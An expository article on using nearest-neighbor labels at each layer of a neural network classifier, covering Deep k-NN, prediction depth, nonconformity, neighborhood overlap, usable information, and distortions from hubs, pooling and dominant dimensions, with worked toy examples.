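# Neighbor labels across the layers of a neural network as evidence of where a decision forms

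## How neighbor labels are read at each layer

A neural network classifier processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers to represent the input, and it does the same for every training example. At each layer, one can find the training examples whose lists are closest to the input's and read their labels. These labels are often mixed in early layers, and in later layers most of them are usually the same. Researchers have taken this change as a sign of where in the network the decision forms.

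Comparing neighbor labels across layers is a readout, a method that infers what a layer contains without changing the network. An intervention changes, retrains or replaces part of the network and measures the effect on its output. The distinction matters because the layer where neighbor labels start to agree may not be the layer where the decision forms. A more basic problem is that the literature uses several similar-sounding measures, which can give quite different results for the same image.

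### Classifiers, layers and representations

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For a malware detector, the inputs might be PDF files and the classes "benign" and "malicious". A neural network learns to do this from training examples, each of which is an input paired with a label that gives its class. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control its calculations, until most of its predictions on these examples are right. The weights then stay fixed, and the network can classify inputs that were not in the training set.

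Write $x$ for an input and $f_1, \dots, f_L$ for the layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before it:

$$r_0(x) = x, \qquad r_\ell(x) = f_\ell\bigl(r_{\ell-1}(x)\bigr) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

The list $r_\ell(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at layer $\ell$, with the input counted as layer 0. At the end, the softmax function usually turns the network's scores into one positive number per class, and these numbers sum to one. The class with the largest number is the predicted label $\hat{y}(x)$, which may differ from the true label $y(x)$.

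A list of two numbers fixes a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three fixes a point in a room. Distance is calculated the same way for longer lists, which fix points in spaces nobody can picture. For example, ResNet152, an image classifier with roughly 150 layers, takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers and outputs 1,000, one for each class, according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025).

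Two such points are close when the layer gives similar outputs for the two inputs, but the inputs may not show the same thing. In *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), a work on training image encoders, several of the training images nearest to a photograph of a polar bear shared its color or background but not its class. Neighbors are more likely to share a class in a classifier's last layers, because training pushes images of one class together there.

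### The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors procedure

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, set out a procedure for checking a classifier's predictions, which later researchers have adapted. They proposed that a prediction should count as credible only if the training data support it at every layer, not just at the output. The procedure collects neighbor labels as follows.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way. Then pass every training example through it once more and store the output of each layer, together with the example's label.
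2. Pass the test input through the network and record its representation at each of the layers $1, \dots, L$.
3. At each layer, search the stored representations for the $k$ that lie closest to the test input's representation at that same layer.
4. Look up the labels of those $k$ training examples and keep them as that layer's collection, with repeats. If 60 of 75 neighbors are cats, "cat" goes in 60 times.

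This gives $L$ collections of $k$ labels for a single input. Papernot and McDaniel used $k = 75$, so a four-layer network would yield 300 labels per image. Their procedure then compares these labels with those of held-out examples to produce a calibrated confidence.

They also proposed a hypothesis about the collections. An input starts out in its correct class, they argued, because the picture itself is a representation, and a picture of a panda already belongs to the panda class. If the network then labels it "school bus", some layer must have moved the representation away from the pandas and toward the buses. The neighbors' labels should change with that move, so a change between lower and higher layers would mark a misprediction. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that an input in its correct class has neighbors from that class. Whether the idea holds for real mispredictions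 has to be tested by experiment.

### Choices that change the neighbors

Nearly every step of the procedure leaves room for choice, and different groups have chosen differently.

Take distance first. Papernot and McDaniel ranked neighbors by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used ordinary Euclidean distance:

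$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \lVert u - v\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2}.$$

Cosine and Euclidean distance can pick different neighbors. From the point (1, 1), the point (4, 4) is a perfect match by cosine because it lies in the same direction, but (1, 2) is much nearer by Euclidean distance. In practice the difference may be small. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares both distances at all twelve layers of a network for tables of data, measuring how often the vote of five neighbors matched the network's own prediction. The two rates never differed by more than 0.007. This result covers only one network, and the rates are averages over many inputs, so individual neighbor lists may have differed more.

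Finding neighbors by comparing an input with every stored example is slow when each representation has tens of thousands of numbers. Papernot and McDaniel therefore used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar representations into the same bucket so that the search only has to cover that bucket. This is fast but can miss a true neighbor. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the procedure to text and used a slower but more accurate search with a k-d tree, which divides the space into regions. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compressed the representations and then ran an approximate search, because users of an interactive tool want answers quickly.

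Wallace and colleagues also labeled each neighbor with the network's own prediction for that training example instead of its data-set label. The two labels match for most training examples, but not for those the network gets wrong, which may well include mislabeled ones. A vote over data-set labels shows how people labeled similar examples, while a vote over predicted labels shows how the network classifies them. From here on, "neighbor labels" means data-set labels.

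The number of neighbors, $k$, seems to matter fairly little, within limits. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, tried $k$ = 3, 10 and 30 on one image classifier and settled on 30. The accuracy of the neighbors' vote varied about as much as it did between networks trained from different random starting points. Doimo and colleagues also used 30, a tenth of the 300 images they had per class, and saw the same trends over a wide range of values. At $k = 300$ the transition in the last layers became hard to see, presumably because a neighborhood that large has to include essentially the whole class, outliers too, before it looks pure. Both checks concern averages over a data set, so they don't establish that the reading for any single image is stable when $k$ changes.

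Researchers also have to decide which points in the network count as layers. Baldock and colleagues took readings at the input, at selected operations inside the network, and after the softmax. They found that the neighbors' vote was more accurate just before a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, than just after it, so they used the earlier point. Because layers are chosen this way, layer 5 in one network is not comparable to layer 5 in another, and Baldock and colleagues rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1 for some comparisons between architectures. With text, sentences vary in length, but measuring distance requires lists of numbers of equal length. Wallace and colleagues therefore used either the final state of a network that reads word by word or the largest value of each number across the sentence.

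An input from the training set is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero, so counting its own label would inflate the agreement. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), a study of language models, excludes each point from its own neighbor list.

### Four images of cats

Suppose a network with four layers sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and take $k = 10$. Four test images, A to D, all show cats. The network predicts cat for A and B, and dog for C and D. At each layer the ten nearest training examples give the predicted label this many votes:

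| Image | True label | Predicted label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | cat | cat | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| C | cat | dog | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| D | cat | dog | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

There are only two classes, so the remaining votes go to the other class. Most of B's neighbors are dogs at layers 0 and 1, and most of C's neighbors are cats through layer 2.

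Let $N_\ell(x)$ be the set of the $k$ nearest training examples at layer $\ell$, and $y_i$ the label of training example $i$. The share of neighbors that carry some label $c$ is

$$a_\ell(x,c) = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\{\, i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i = c \,\}\bigr|.$$

Listed layer by layer, these shares form the agreement profile of $x$ for the label $c$. The profile is $a_\ell(x,\hat{y}(x))$ for the predicted label and $a_\ell(x,y(x))$ for the true label. The two profiles are identical for A and B because the prediction is right. For C, the profile for the predicted label rises from 0.2 to 1.0, while the profile for the true label falls from 0.8 to 0. An agreement profile can be interpreted only if its label is specified, and published work uses different labels. Wallace and colleagues used the predicted label. *LocaLeJEPA* uses the true label, under the name neighborhood class consistency. Meng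 and colleagues instead measured disagreement, as the share of neighbors with another label. Baldock and colleagues plotted shares for the true label and for the consensus class, the class that most networks in an ensemble predict for an input none of them was trained on.

The neighbors can also simply vote. A k-NN probe at layer $\ell$ is a classifier that gives $x$ the most common label among its neighbors there:

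$$p_\ell(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; a_\ell(x,c).$$

This is the standard rule of nearest-neighbor classification, as in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026). *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) uses the simplest version, $k = 1$, and measures at each layer how often the nearest neighbor's label matches the network's prediction.

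A class needs at least half the neighbors to win a two-class vote, but it can win with very few when there are many classes. *LocaLeJEPA* reports that under one training method only about 13% of the 20 nearest images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, shared the class of the image in question. That is fewer than three of the 20, yet a k-NN probe can still name the correct class if the other seventeen or so votes are spread widely across other classes.

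A cruder measure is the number of distinct labels among the neighbors,

$$d_\ell(x) = \bigl|\{\, y_i : i \in N_\ell(x) \,\}\bigr|,$$

which Papernot and McDaniel plotted for traffic signs, a task with 43 classes. It needs neither the predicted nor the true label. It also ignores proportions, so nine cats and one dog count the same as five of each. For B and for C it runs 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 across the five layers. The measure cannot separate an image that the network gets right from one that it gets wrong, even though the neighbors moved in opposite directions.

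### Nonconformity: one number from all the layers

Papernot and McDaniel needed a single score for how poorly the training data support a candidate label. Their nonconformity counts the neighbors with any other label and adds up the counts over the layers:

$$\alpha(x,c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl|\{\, i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \neq c \,\}\bigr| = k\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(1 - a_\ell(x,c)\bigr).$$

The sum starts at layer 1, so the neighbors of the raw input don't count. The score runs from 0, when every neighbor at every layer has the label $c$, to $kL$, when none does. In the example the maximum is 40. For the predicted label the four images score:

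- A: 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1
- B: 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10
- C: 7 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 15
- D: 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2

Wallace and colleagues instead reported the percentage of neighbors in the predicted class, which they called conformity. Pooled over the four layers, conformity is 97.5% for A, 75% for B, 62.5% for C and 95% for D.

The score can be computed for any candidate label, not only the predicted one. For the correct label, "cat", C scores 25 and D scores 38. So in both cases the neighbors support the network's wrong answer more than the right one, and overwhelmingly so for D.

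Nonconformity adds up the neighbors that disagree with the prediction across layers, so it doesn't show at which layers they disagree. Suppose a fifth image, also classified as a dog, has 6, 6, 6 and 7 dogs among its neighbors at layers 1 to 4. Its nonconformity is 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15, the same as C's. But its neighbors include a modest, nearly constant majority of dogs at those layers, whereas C's go from mostly cats to all dogs. If the hypothesis is that a change between lower and higher layers marks a misprediction, nonconformity omits the information needed to test it, and one has to use the agreement profile, which shows the disagreement at each layer.

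### Prediction depth: where the vote stops changing

Baldock and colleagues kept the order and threw away the vote counts. Their prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every k-NN probe gives the network's final prediction:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\, \ell : p_m(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for all } m \ge \ell \,\}.$$

The easiest way to compute the depth is to work backward from the last layer until a probe disagrees with the network's prediction. The depth is the number of the next layer toward the output. For B the last disagreement is at layer 1, so the depth is 2. For C it is at layer 2, so the depth is 3. A and D have no disagreement, and their depth is 0 because the vote among their neighbors in raw pixel space already matches the network's prediction.

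Prediction depth can be computed only after the network has finished, because it depends on the final prediction. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) calls a similar formula "retrospective" for this reason. That formula is for networks that process tabular data, and it uses each layer's predicted class instead of a neighbors' vote. Prediction depth is also sensitive to a single late change in the neighbors' vote. If the final answer is "cat" and cats led among an image's neighbors at layers 0, 1, 2 and 4 but lost by a vote or two at layer 3, the depth would be 4, even though the neighbors favored the final answer at nearly every layer.

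Baldock and colleagues considered using the true label but chose the predicted one, because misclassified inputs would otherwise have needed a rule of their own. For example, the last-layer neighbors of C and D are all dogs, so there is no layer from which the probes consistently predict cat. With the predicted label, every input gets a depth except those for which even the vote after the softmax differs from the network's prediction, and these were always fewer than 1 in 10,000.

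They also had a reason to prefer neighbors to the common alternative, logistic regression, which looks for flat boundaries between the classes in a layer's space. On VGG16, an image classifier, such boundaries completely separated the training images after the first convolution, the first processing step, so every training image would look settled almost at once. The neighbors' vote stayed less accurate until the classes had clustered, so it could still tell layers apart. That makes k-NN probes a sensible choice, but it also means that the depth at which a prediction looks settled depends on the probe, because information that separates the classes can be present well before the neighbors agree.

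Images A and D are both cats, but the network calls A a cat and D a dog. Both have a prediction depth of 0, their nonconformity scores are 1 and 2 respectively, and their profiles for the predicted label differ by a single vote, at layer 2. Any measure built from the predicted label therefore gives nearly the same result for both. Only the true label separates them, and a user of the classifier doesn't have it. The hypothesis about changing labels doesn't help either, because most of D's neighbors are dogs at every layer. The majority label among the neighbors changes only for B and C, and the network classifies B correctly.

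### Neighborhood overlap: averages over a data set

The measures so far describe one input at a time. Doimo and colleagues were after the behavior of whole layers, and defined neighborhood overlap as an average over all $N$ images in their set. It comes in two versions. One compares the neighbors at two layers $\ell$ and $m$:

$$\chi^{\ell,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\bigl|N_\ell(x_i)\cap N_m(x_i)\bigr|}{k}.$$

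The other compares the neighbors at one layer with the true labels:

$$\chi^{\ell,\mathrm{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_\ell(x_i, y_i).$$

The overlap between two layers is the average share of neighbors they have in common, regardless of labels. All ten of A's neighbors are cats at layers 2, 3 and 4, but if they were ten different cats at each layer, the overlap between those layers would be 0 for this image, while its label agreement would still be perfect. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* adapts the idea for neighboring layers of language models, but divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors across the two lists. This gives a lower value when the lists match only partly. If two layers share five of ten neighbors, the overlap of Doimo and colleagues is 5/10, and the adapted measure is 5/15.

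The overlap with the true labels is the agreement profile for the true label, averaged over images. Averaging is useful for comparing layers, but it can hide nearly everything about single images. For the four cats, the average share of cat neighbors from layer 0 to layer 4 is 0.525, 0.525, 0.6, 0.525 and 0.5. This average changes little, even though B's cat neighbors rise from 3 to 10 and C's fall from 8 to 0.

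## What the readings can show in principle, and what distorts them

For many mispredicted inputs, no layer moves the representation from the correct class toward the wrong one. The idea that a change in neighbor labels marks a misprediction depends on there being such a layer. Papernot and McDaniel wrote that when a network predicts the wrong class, "there is necessarily one of its layers that transformed the input's representation" in this way. If that were true of every mispredicted input, each would have a turning point in its agreement profile that showed which layer went wrong.

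### Does one layer have to go wrong?

The argument relies on the premise that the input starts out in its correct class, and on reasoning backward from the output. The last layer assigns a class, so the representation it received must have been typical of that class, and the same applies to each earlier layer.

Being "in a class" means different things at different steps here. A photograph of a cat shows a cat, and nothing the network does can change that. The network's eventual answer doesn't change along the way either. Write $F_\ell$ for everything the network does after layer $\ell$, up to and including the choice of a label. With fixed weights,

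$$F_\ell\bigl(r_\ell(x)\bigr) = \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{for every } \ell = 0, \dots, L.$$

If a network will classify a cat as a dog, the raw pixels already determine that answer, and no layer changes it. Only the labels of the nearest training examples can change from layer to layer, so an argument about where the decision forms has to be about those labels.

Read that way, the argument is valid only if the majority label at layer 0 differs from the one at the last layer. If most neighbors are cats at layer 0 and most are dogs at the last layer, the cats must lose their majority somewhere in between. But if most neighbors are already dogs at layer 0, as they were for image D in the earlier example, the majority doesn't have to change at any layer.

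How often the condition holds depends on the data. Baldock and colleagues found that the large majority of images in Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, have a prediction depth of 0. For these images, a vote among the neighbors in pixel space already gives the network's final answer, which is usually right. Doimo and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs, by contrast, form two large groups in pixel space, roughly the light ones and the dark ones, with the classes mixed together. The neighbors of a panda in the snow are other bright pictures, whatever they show. For data like these, the condition fails for most images, including those that the network classifies correctly.

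Even when the condition holds, the layer where the majority changes may not be the one that contributed most to the error. Suppose a cat that the network calls a dog has 9, 8, 6, 4 and 1 cats among its ten neighbors at layers 0 to 4. The cats lose their majority at layer 3, where the count falls below five, but the count drops by two there, the same as at layer 2, and by three at layer 4.

Neighbor labels also normally change between layers when the network classifies an input correctly. In Papernot and McDaniel's traffic-sign experiment, the number of distinct labels among the 75 neighbors fell from the lower layers to the higher ones for unaltered signs too. A turning point is therefore not enough to show that the network made an error, and an error can occur without one.

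### Later layers add no information about the label

The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, implies that a network's layers cannot add information about what the picture shows beyond what the input already contains. Rising agreement therefore cannot mark the point where the network first obtains that information.

The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

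$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone sees the representation $R$, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it and from nothing else that varies with the input. It follows that

$$I(Y;r_0) \ge I(Y;r_1) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;r_L).$$

Applying $f_\ell$ to the representation at layer $\ell - 1$ gives the representation at layer $\ell$, so any information about the label in the later representation is also in the earlier one. The earlier one may contain information that the later one lacks, because a layer can map two different inputs to the same list of numbers. The network's weights reflect the training labels, but they are the same for every input, so they can't make the later representation more informative about the label than the earlier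 one.

The share of nearest neighbors with the right label can rise from 0 to 1 even when the information about the label stays constant. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, labeled "odd" or "even", and a single layer outputs the remainder after division by 2. Each number already determines its label, so the layer can't add information about the label. Before the layer, the two nearest neighbors of 40 are 39 and 41, both odd. After it, every even number is at 0 and every odd number is at 1, so all the nearest neighbors of 40 are even.

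Something similar happens in real networks. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier whose input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer, so it has discarded nothing up to that point. It was as accurate on ImageNet as ordinary networks with a similar number of layers, and its classes still separated progressively with depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) concludes more generally that networks produce representations that are useful for computation, and that information content is the wrong way to describe their progress. When neighbor labels start to agree, images of one class have become closer to each other than to the rest. The final layers depend on this change, but it doesn't show when the network discovered the label.

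Even within one trained network, the layer where classes appear to separate can depend on the probe. Baldock and colleagues compared two probes on VGG16 using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With logistic regression, the classes appeared to separate at the first convolution, but with k-NN probes they appeared to separate only near the end of the network.

The early date is no more trustworthy than the late one. At this image size, the first convolution of VGG16 outputs 65,536 numbers per image, more than the 50,000 training images. Once a nonlinear step has spread the images over that many dimensions, flat boundaries can often separate them under any labeling, even a random one. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) proves a related result, that widening a layer tends to make its outputs easier to separate. Perfect separation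 of the training set is therefore weak evidence that the boundary has anything to do with cats. A better test, which Baldock and colleagues also ran, is to fit the boundaries on half of the images and predict the labels of the other half. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) warns more generally that a probe's estimate of information depends on the capacity of the probe and on how separable the representation is.

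### Usable information and what Proposition 1 proves

If the information never grows, a theory of these readings needs a quantity that can, such as V-usable information, which counts only what a stated family of predictors can extract. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) takes this quantity from earlier work by Xu and colleagues and uses encryption to motivate it. Encrypting an image without loss leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, but makes the label much harder to predict for anyone with limited computing power.

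Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family, for example all convolutional networks of a certain size, or all votes among 29 neighbors. For a predictor $g$ in the family, $g[R](Y)$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label $Y$ after seeing $R$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 g[R](Y)\bigr], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R),$$

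where $\varnothing$ is a blank input that reveals nothing. One can also compute the difference for a single example. With two equally common classes, a predictor that sees only the blank input gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, at a cost of 1 bit. If seeing the image raises this to 0.9, the cost falls to 0.15 bits, and the example carries 0.85 bits of usable information. If seeing the image lowers the probability to 0.25, the cost is 2 bits and the usable information is −1.

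The data-processing inequality doesn't limit this quantity, so a layer can raise it by performing computations that the predictors in the family can't perform themselves. In the toy case, a vote among the two nearest neighbors can extract no useful information before the division and a full bit after it. A rising agreement profile is best understood as growth in the information that a neighbors' vote can use.

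Murali and colleagues go further and connect usable information to prediction depth. Their Proposition 1 compares two data sets, $D_s$ with a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task) and $D_i$ without it. Informally, if examples in $D_s$ have sufficiently lower prediction depths on average, then $D_s$ contains more information that a convolutional network can use. The formal version makes four assumptions about a network with $L$ layers and two depths $a \le b$:

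1. **Good training.** From any layer onward, the rest of the network is the best predictor in its family.
2. **Enough layers.** The layers after $b$ can represent everything that a vote among 29 neighbors can, and more. Such votes can in turn represent more than a linear function can.
3. **Steady growth.** From each layer to the next, the information usable by the neighbors' vote rises by at least $\tau$ and at most $\varepsilon$.
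4. **Separated depths.** A share $1-\psi$ of the examples in $D_s$, which is more than half, has a prediction depth of at most $a$. The same share of $D_i$ has a depth greater than $b$. In addition, $a < L - \psi h$, where $h$ is the largest value of $-\log p(y)$ over the classes.

The proof then derives a lower bound for one data set and an upper bound for the other:

$$I(D_s) \ge (1-\psi)\,\delta + (b-a)\,\tau, \qquad I(D_i) \le (1-\psi)\,\delta + (L-b)\,\varepsilon + \psi h.$$

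Here $\delta$ is the usable information that, according to the proof, an example must have by the time it reaches its prediction depth. Murali and colleagues write that the result follows from comparing the bounds. For that, however, the lower bound has to be at least as large as the upper one, which means that

$$(b-a)\,\tau \ge (L-b)\,\varepsilon + \psi h.$$

The four assumptions don't guarantee this inequality. They allow $a = b$, which makes the left side zero and the right side positive. The proposition therefore needs the inequality as a further assumption. This assumption is demanding because it requires substantial growth at every layer between $a$ and $b$, whereas in ResNet152 the neighbors' agreement with the true label stays close to zero through most of the network.

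The proof also assumes that once an example reaches its prediction depth, its neighbors carry usable information about the true label. But prediction depth doesn't depend on the true label. Image D had a depth of 0 even though almost none of its neighbors shared its true label, so its usable information would be negative. The assumption is reasonable for the training examples that the network classifies correctly, which is most of them, but not for those it misclassifies.

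Even with these repairs, the proposition would be about averages over two data sets. It would not explain why any single image has a low depth. Nor would it show that the network uses the information available to it, or that it decides at the layer where the probes settle. Murali and colleagues report that lower mean depth accompanied more usable information in the two pairs of data sets they compared. That supports the association, but testing for cause would require experiments that change the training data or the network.

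### How much the result depends on the measurement

An agreement profile also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network.

Readings based on fewer neighbors are noisier. If the $k$ neighbors behaved like independent draws from a region where a share $p$ of the examples has some label, the observed share would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For an evenly divided region, that is 0.16 with 10 neighbors, 0.09 with 30 and 0.06 with 75. A majority of 16 to 14 is therefore within the noise, yet it can move an image's prediction depth by several layers. Murali and colleagues found their results insensitive to $k$ between 5 and 30, but they also excluded narrow votes. In two-class tasks, they treated a vote as invalid if the share was within 0.1 of one half, which with 29 neighbors means between 12 and 17 votes for a given label. If any of the last three layers had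 an invalid vote, they left the depth undefined. They introduced the rule for networks that had not finished training, but it would be useful for finished ones too.

Placing some probes before a ReLU and others after it can produce a zigzag, with agreement falling and recovering within a single layer. Baldock and colleagues found that the neighbors' vote is less accurate just after a ReLU than just before it. The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so (−3, 1) and (−0.1, 1) both become (0, 1), and the distance between them disappears.

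Researchers often shrink representations before comparing them, a step called pooling. An early layer of an image classifier produces a grid of numbers for each of many features. If researchers compare the full grids, a cat on the left of a picture differs from the same cat on the right. Averaging each grid to a single number removes that difference, along with all other information about position. For large medical images, Murali and colleagues reduced every grid to 8 by 8, which keeps some information about position.

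In networks that process an image as a series of patches, a few patches can have an extremely large value in one coordinate. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows that these outlier patches look much alike across different images. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1, whose cosine similarity is 0, are both given an extra coordinate with the value 10, their similarity becomes 100/101, or about 0.99. An image summary that gives outlier patches much weight will therefore make unrelated images look like neighbors.

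Approximate search can miss true neighbors, and compressing the representations first, as Meng and colleagues did, changes the distances between them. A missed neighbor matters little if its replacement has the same label, which is likely in the last layers, where classes are tightly clustered. Misses matter more in the early and middle layers, where labels are mixed and the timing of a change is in question. An exact search for a few hundred inputs would show how large the effect is.

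The number of classes determines how much agreement chance alone produces. With ten equally common classes, neighbors drawn at random share the input's class 10% of the time. In the sample that Doimo and colleagues used, which has 300 classes with 300 images each, the figure is 0.33%. A share of 0.10 is therefore what chance would produce in the first case, but thirty times the chance level in the second. Unequal class sizes also distort the readings. Murali and colleagues put the prevalence of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, at 1 in 30 or more in two chest X-ray collections. At 1 in 30, 97% of random neighbors would be labeled "no pneumothorax", and almost every healthy patient would have a prediction depth of 0 even without any clustering. A very rare class has the opposite problem, because a class with only 12 training examples can never hold a majority among 30 neighbors.

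Finally, an input's neighbors can depend on whether the network was trained on it. Training pushes an example toward others with the same label, so an image used in training may have neighbors it would lack if it had been held out. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, holding out a random tenth of the images each time, so every image was used to train some networks and held out from others. The two prediction depths were similar for some images and very different for others. The ImageNet profiles of Doimo and colleagues come from training images, so they show how the network arranges examples whose labels it has already learned. Even held-out images can be affected by their resemblance to training images. Meng and colleagues found test images that people had trouble classifying but that had very similar training images among their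 neighbors in early layers. The network classified them correctly and with too much confidence, presumably because of the resemblance.

### Hubs: training examples that are near everything

The neighbors' vote relies on near neighbors resembling the input. This can fail in spaces with many dimensions, because a few training examples, called hubs, become neighbors of almost everything.

Neighbor readings can be distorted because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with points drawn from a standard normal distribution. In 3 dimensions the distances between points vary widely. In 300 dimensions most are around 25, and none of 10,000 distances is below 20. A point's nearest neighbor is then hardly nearer than the rest, so a little noise can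 change which point is nearest.

A tiny advantage then decides who is nearest. With positions measured from the center of the data,

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

For unrelated points in many dimensions, the last term is usually small compared with the others. The ranking of neighbors for a given $x$ then depends largely on $\lVert y\rVert^2$, which doesn't involve $x$. A training example slightly closer to the center than the others is therefore slightly closer to nearly every input, so it appears in many neighborhoods regardless of what the inputs are.

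Doimo and colleagues found an extreme case of hubs, images that appear in many neighborhoods, in ResNet152. They looked at the 30 nearest neighbors of each of 90,000 images, so an image appears in 30 neighborhoods on average. At layer 34, one image appeared in 75,663 neighborhoods, or 84%. The ten most frequent images appeared in almost half of all neighborhoods. Most hubs were very plain pictures, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. The hubs became more dominant from the input up to layer 34, where the data also varied in the largest number of independent directions.

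A hub of this kind almost always has a different label from the image at the center of the neighborhood. The image that appears most often as a neighbor shares its class with only 299 others in the sample, so its label differs from the central image's in at least 75,364 of its 75,663 neighborhoods, or 99.6%. These mismatches reflect how plain the hub is and where it lies in the space, and they are not evidence of how the network is classifying the central image.

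One hub is one vote in thirty, but several together can decide a vote. Suppose that at some middle layer an image of a cat has ten neighbors, four of which are hubs labeled "dog". The other six are four cats and two dogs, so cats lead among the ordinary neighbors, but the full vote is 6 to 4 for dog. If the network's final answer is "cat", this one layer pushes the prediction depth past it, even if cats led at every earlier layer. Nonconformity also rises. When the hubs disappear in later layers, agreement jumps, which looks the same as a class forming. Hubs can also create false agreement if they carry the predicted label. Doimo and colleagues counted how often hubs appear, but not how many votes they change, so the size of the effect on individual prediction depths remains unknown.

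Language models have hubs too. Nielsen and colleagues passed 50,000 short pieces of text from each of three collections through five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the representations at the last layer. They called a point a hub if it was among the $k = 10$ nearest neighbors of at least 100 others. Using Euclidean distance, they found hubs in all five models, and these hubs were neighbors of texts with quite different meanings. Scaling every representation to the same length, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, didn't solve the problem in general.

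They also examined a comparison that language models make themselves. To predict the next word, a model compares its representation of the text with a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Hubs are even more pronounced in this comparison, but they are common items such as "the" and the comma, which are often the correct prediction. On one collection, the model Pythia was correct 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. Hubs are therefore harmless, even useful, in a comparison that the network learned to make, but the k-NN readings use a distance that the researcher chose and that the network may never compute. Nielsen and colleagues advise using such distances only with a correction for hubs.

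### Dominant dimensions and the choice of distance

A few coordinates can also dominate the distance between examples. For two examples drawn at random, each coordinate's average contribution to the squared Euclidean distance is proportional to its variance. A coordinate with 41% of the total variance therefore contributes 41% of the average squared distance, even if it is unrelated to the classes.

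That figure comes from Parupudi (2026), *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, which measured it in GPT-2, an older language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers. Pairs of random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so cosine could hardly tell them apart. Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on 19 such networks, using seven collections of sentence pairs, and checked how well each measure reproduced the data's similarity labels. In ten networks, variance was well spread across the coordinates and no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, where single coordinates held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average, from a mean of only 0.324 for cosine. The alternatives that did well either compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute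 differences instead of squares, so one huge coordinate counts for less.

To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine affected networks, this eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage and raised cosine's correlation to 0.417. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the ten well-spread networks, removing the top ten directions made cosine slightly worse, presumably because those directions carry meaning. Parupudi scored sentence pairs using one representation per sentence and did not examine neighbor labels layer by layer, so the consequence for agreement profiles is an inference, though a likely one.

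In the hidden layers of language models, a few dimensions can hold a disproportionate share of the variance. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single dimension held about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% depending on the model, and the five largest together held about 19%. Typical similarity also differs between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between different prompts of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 for Pythia, with little change across layers. A fixed similarity threshold therefore can't be carried from one model to another, because a similarity of 0.8 is ordinary in Pythia but would be remarkable in Llama or Mistral. Rankings within one layer of one model are still meaningful.

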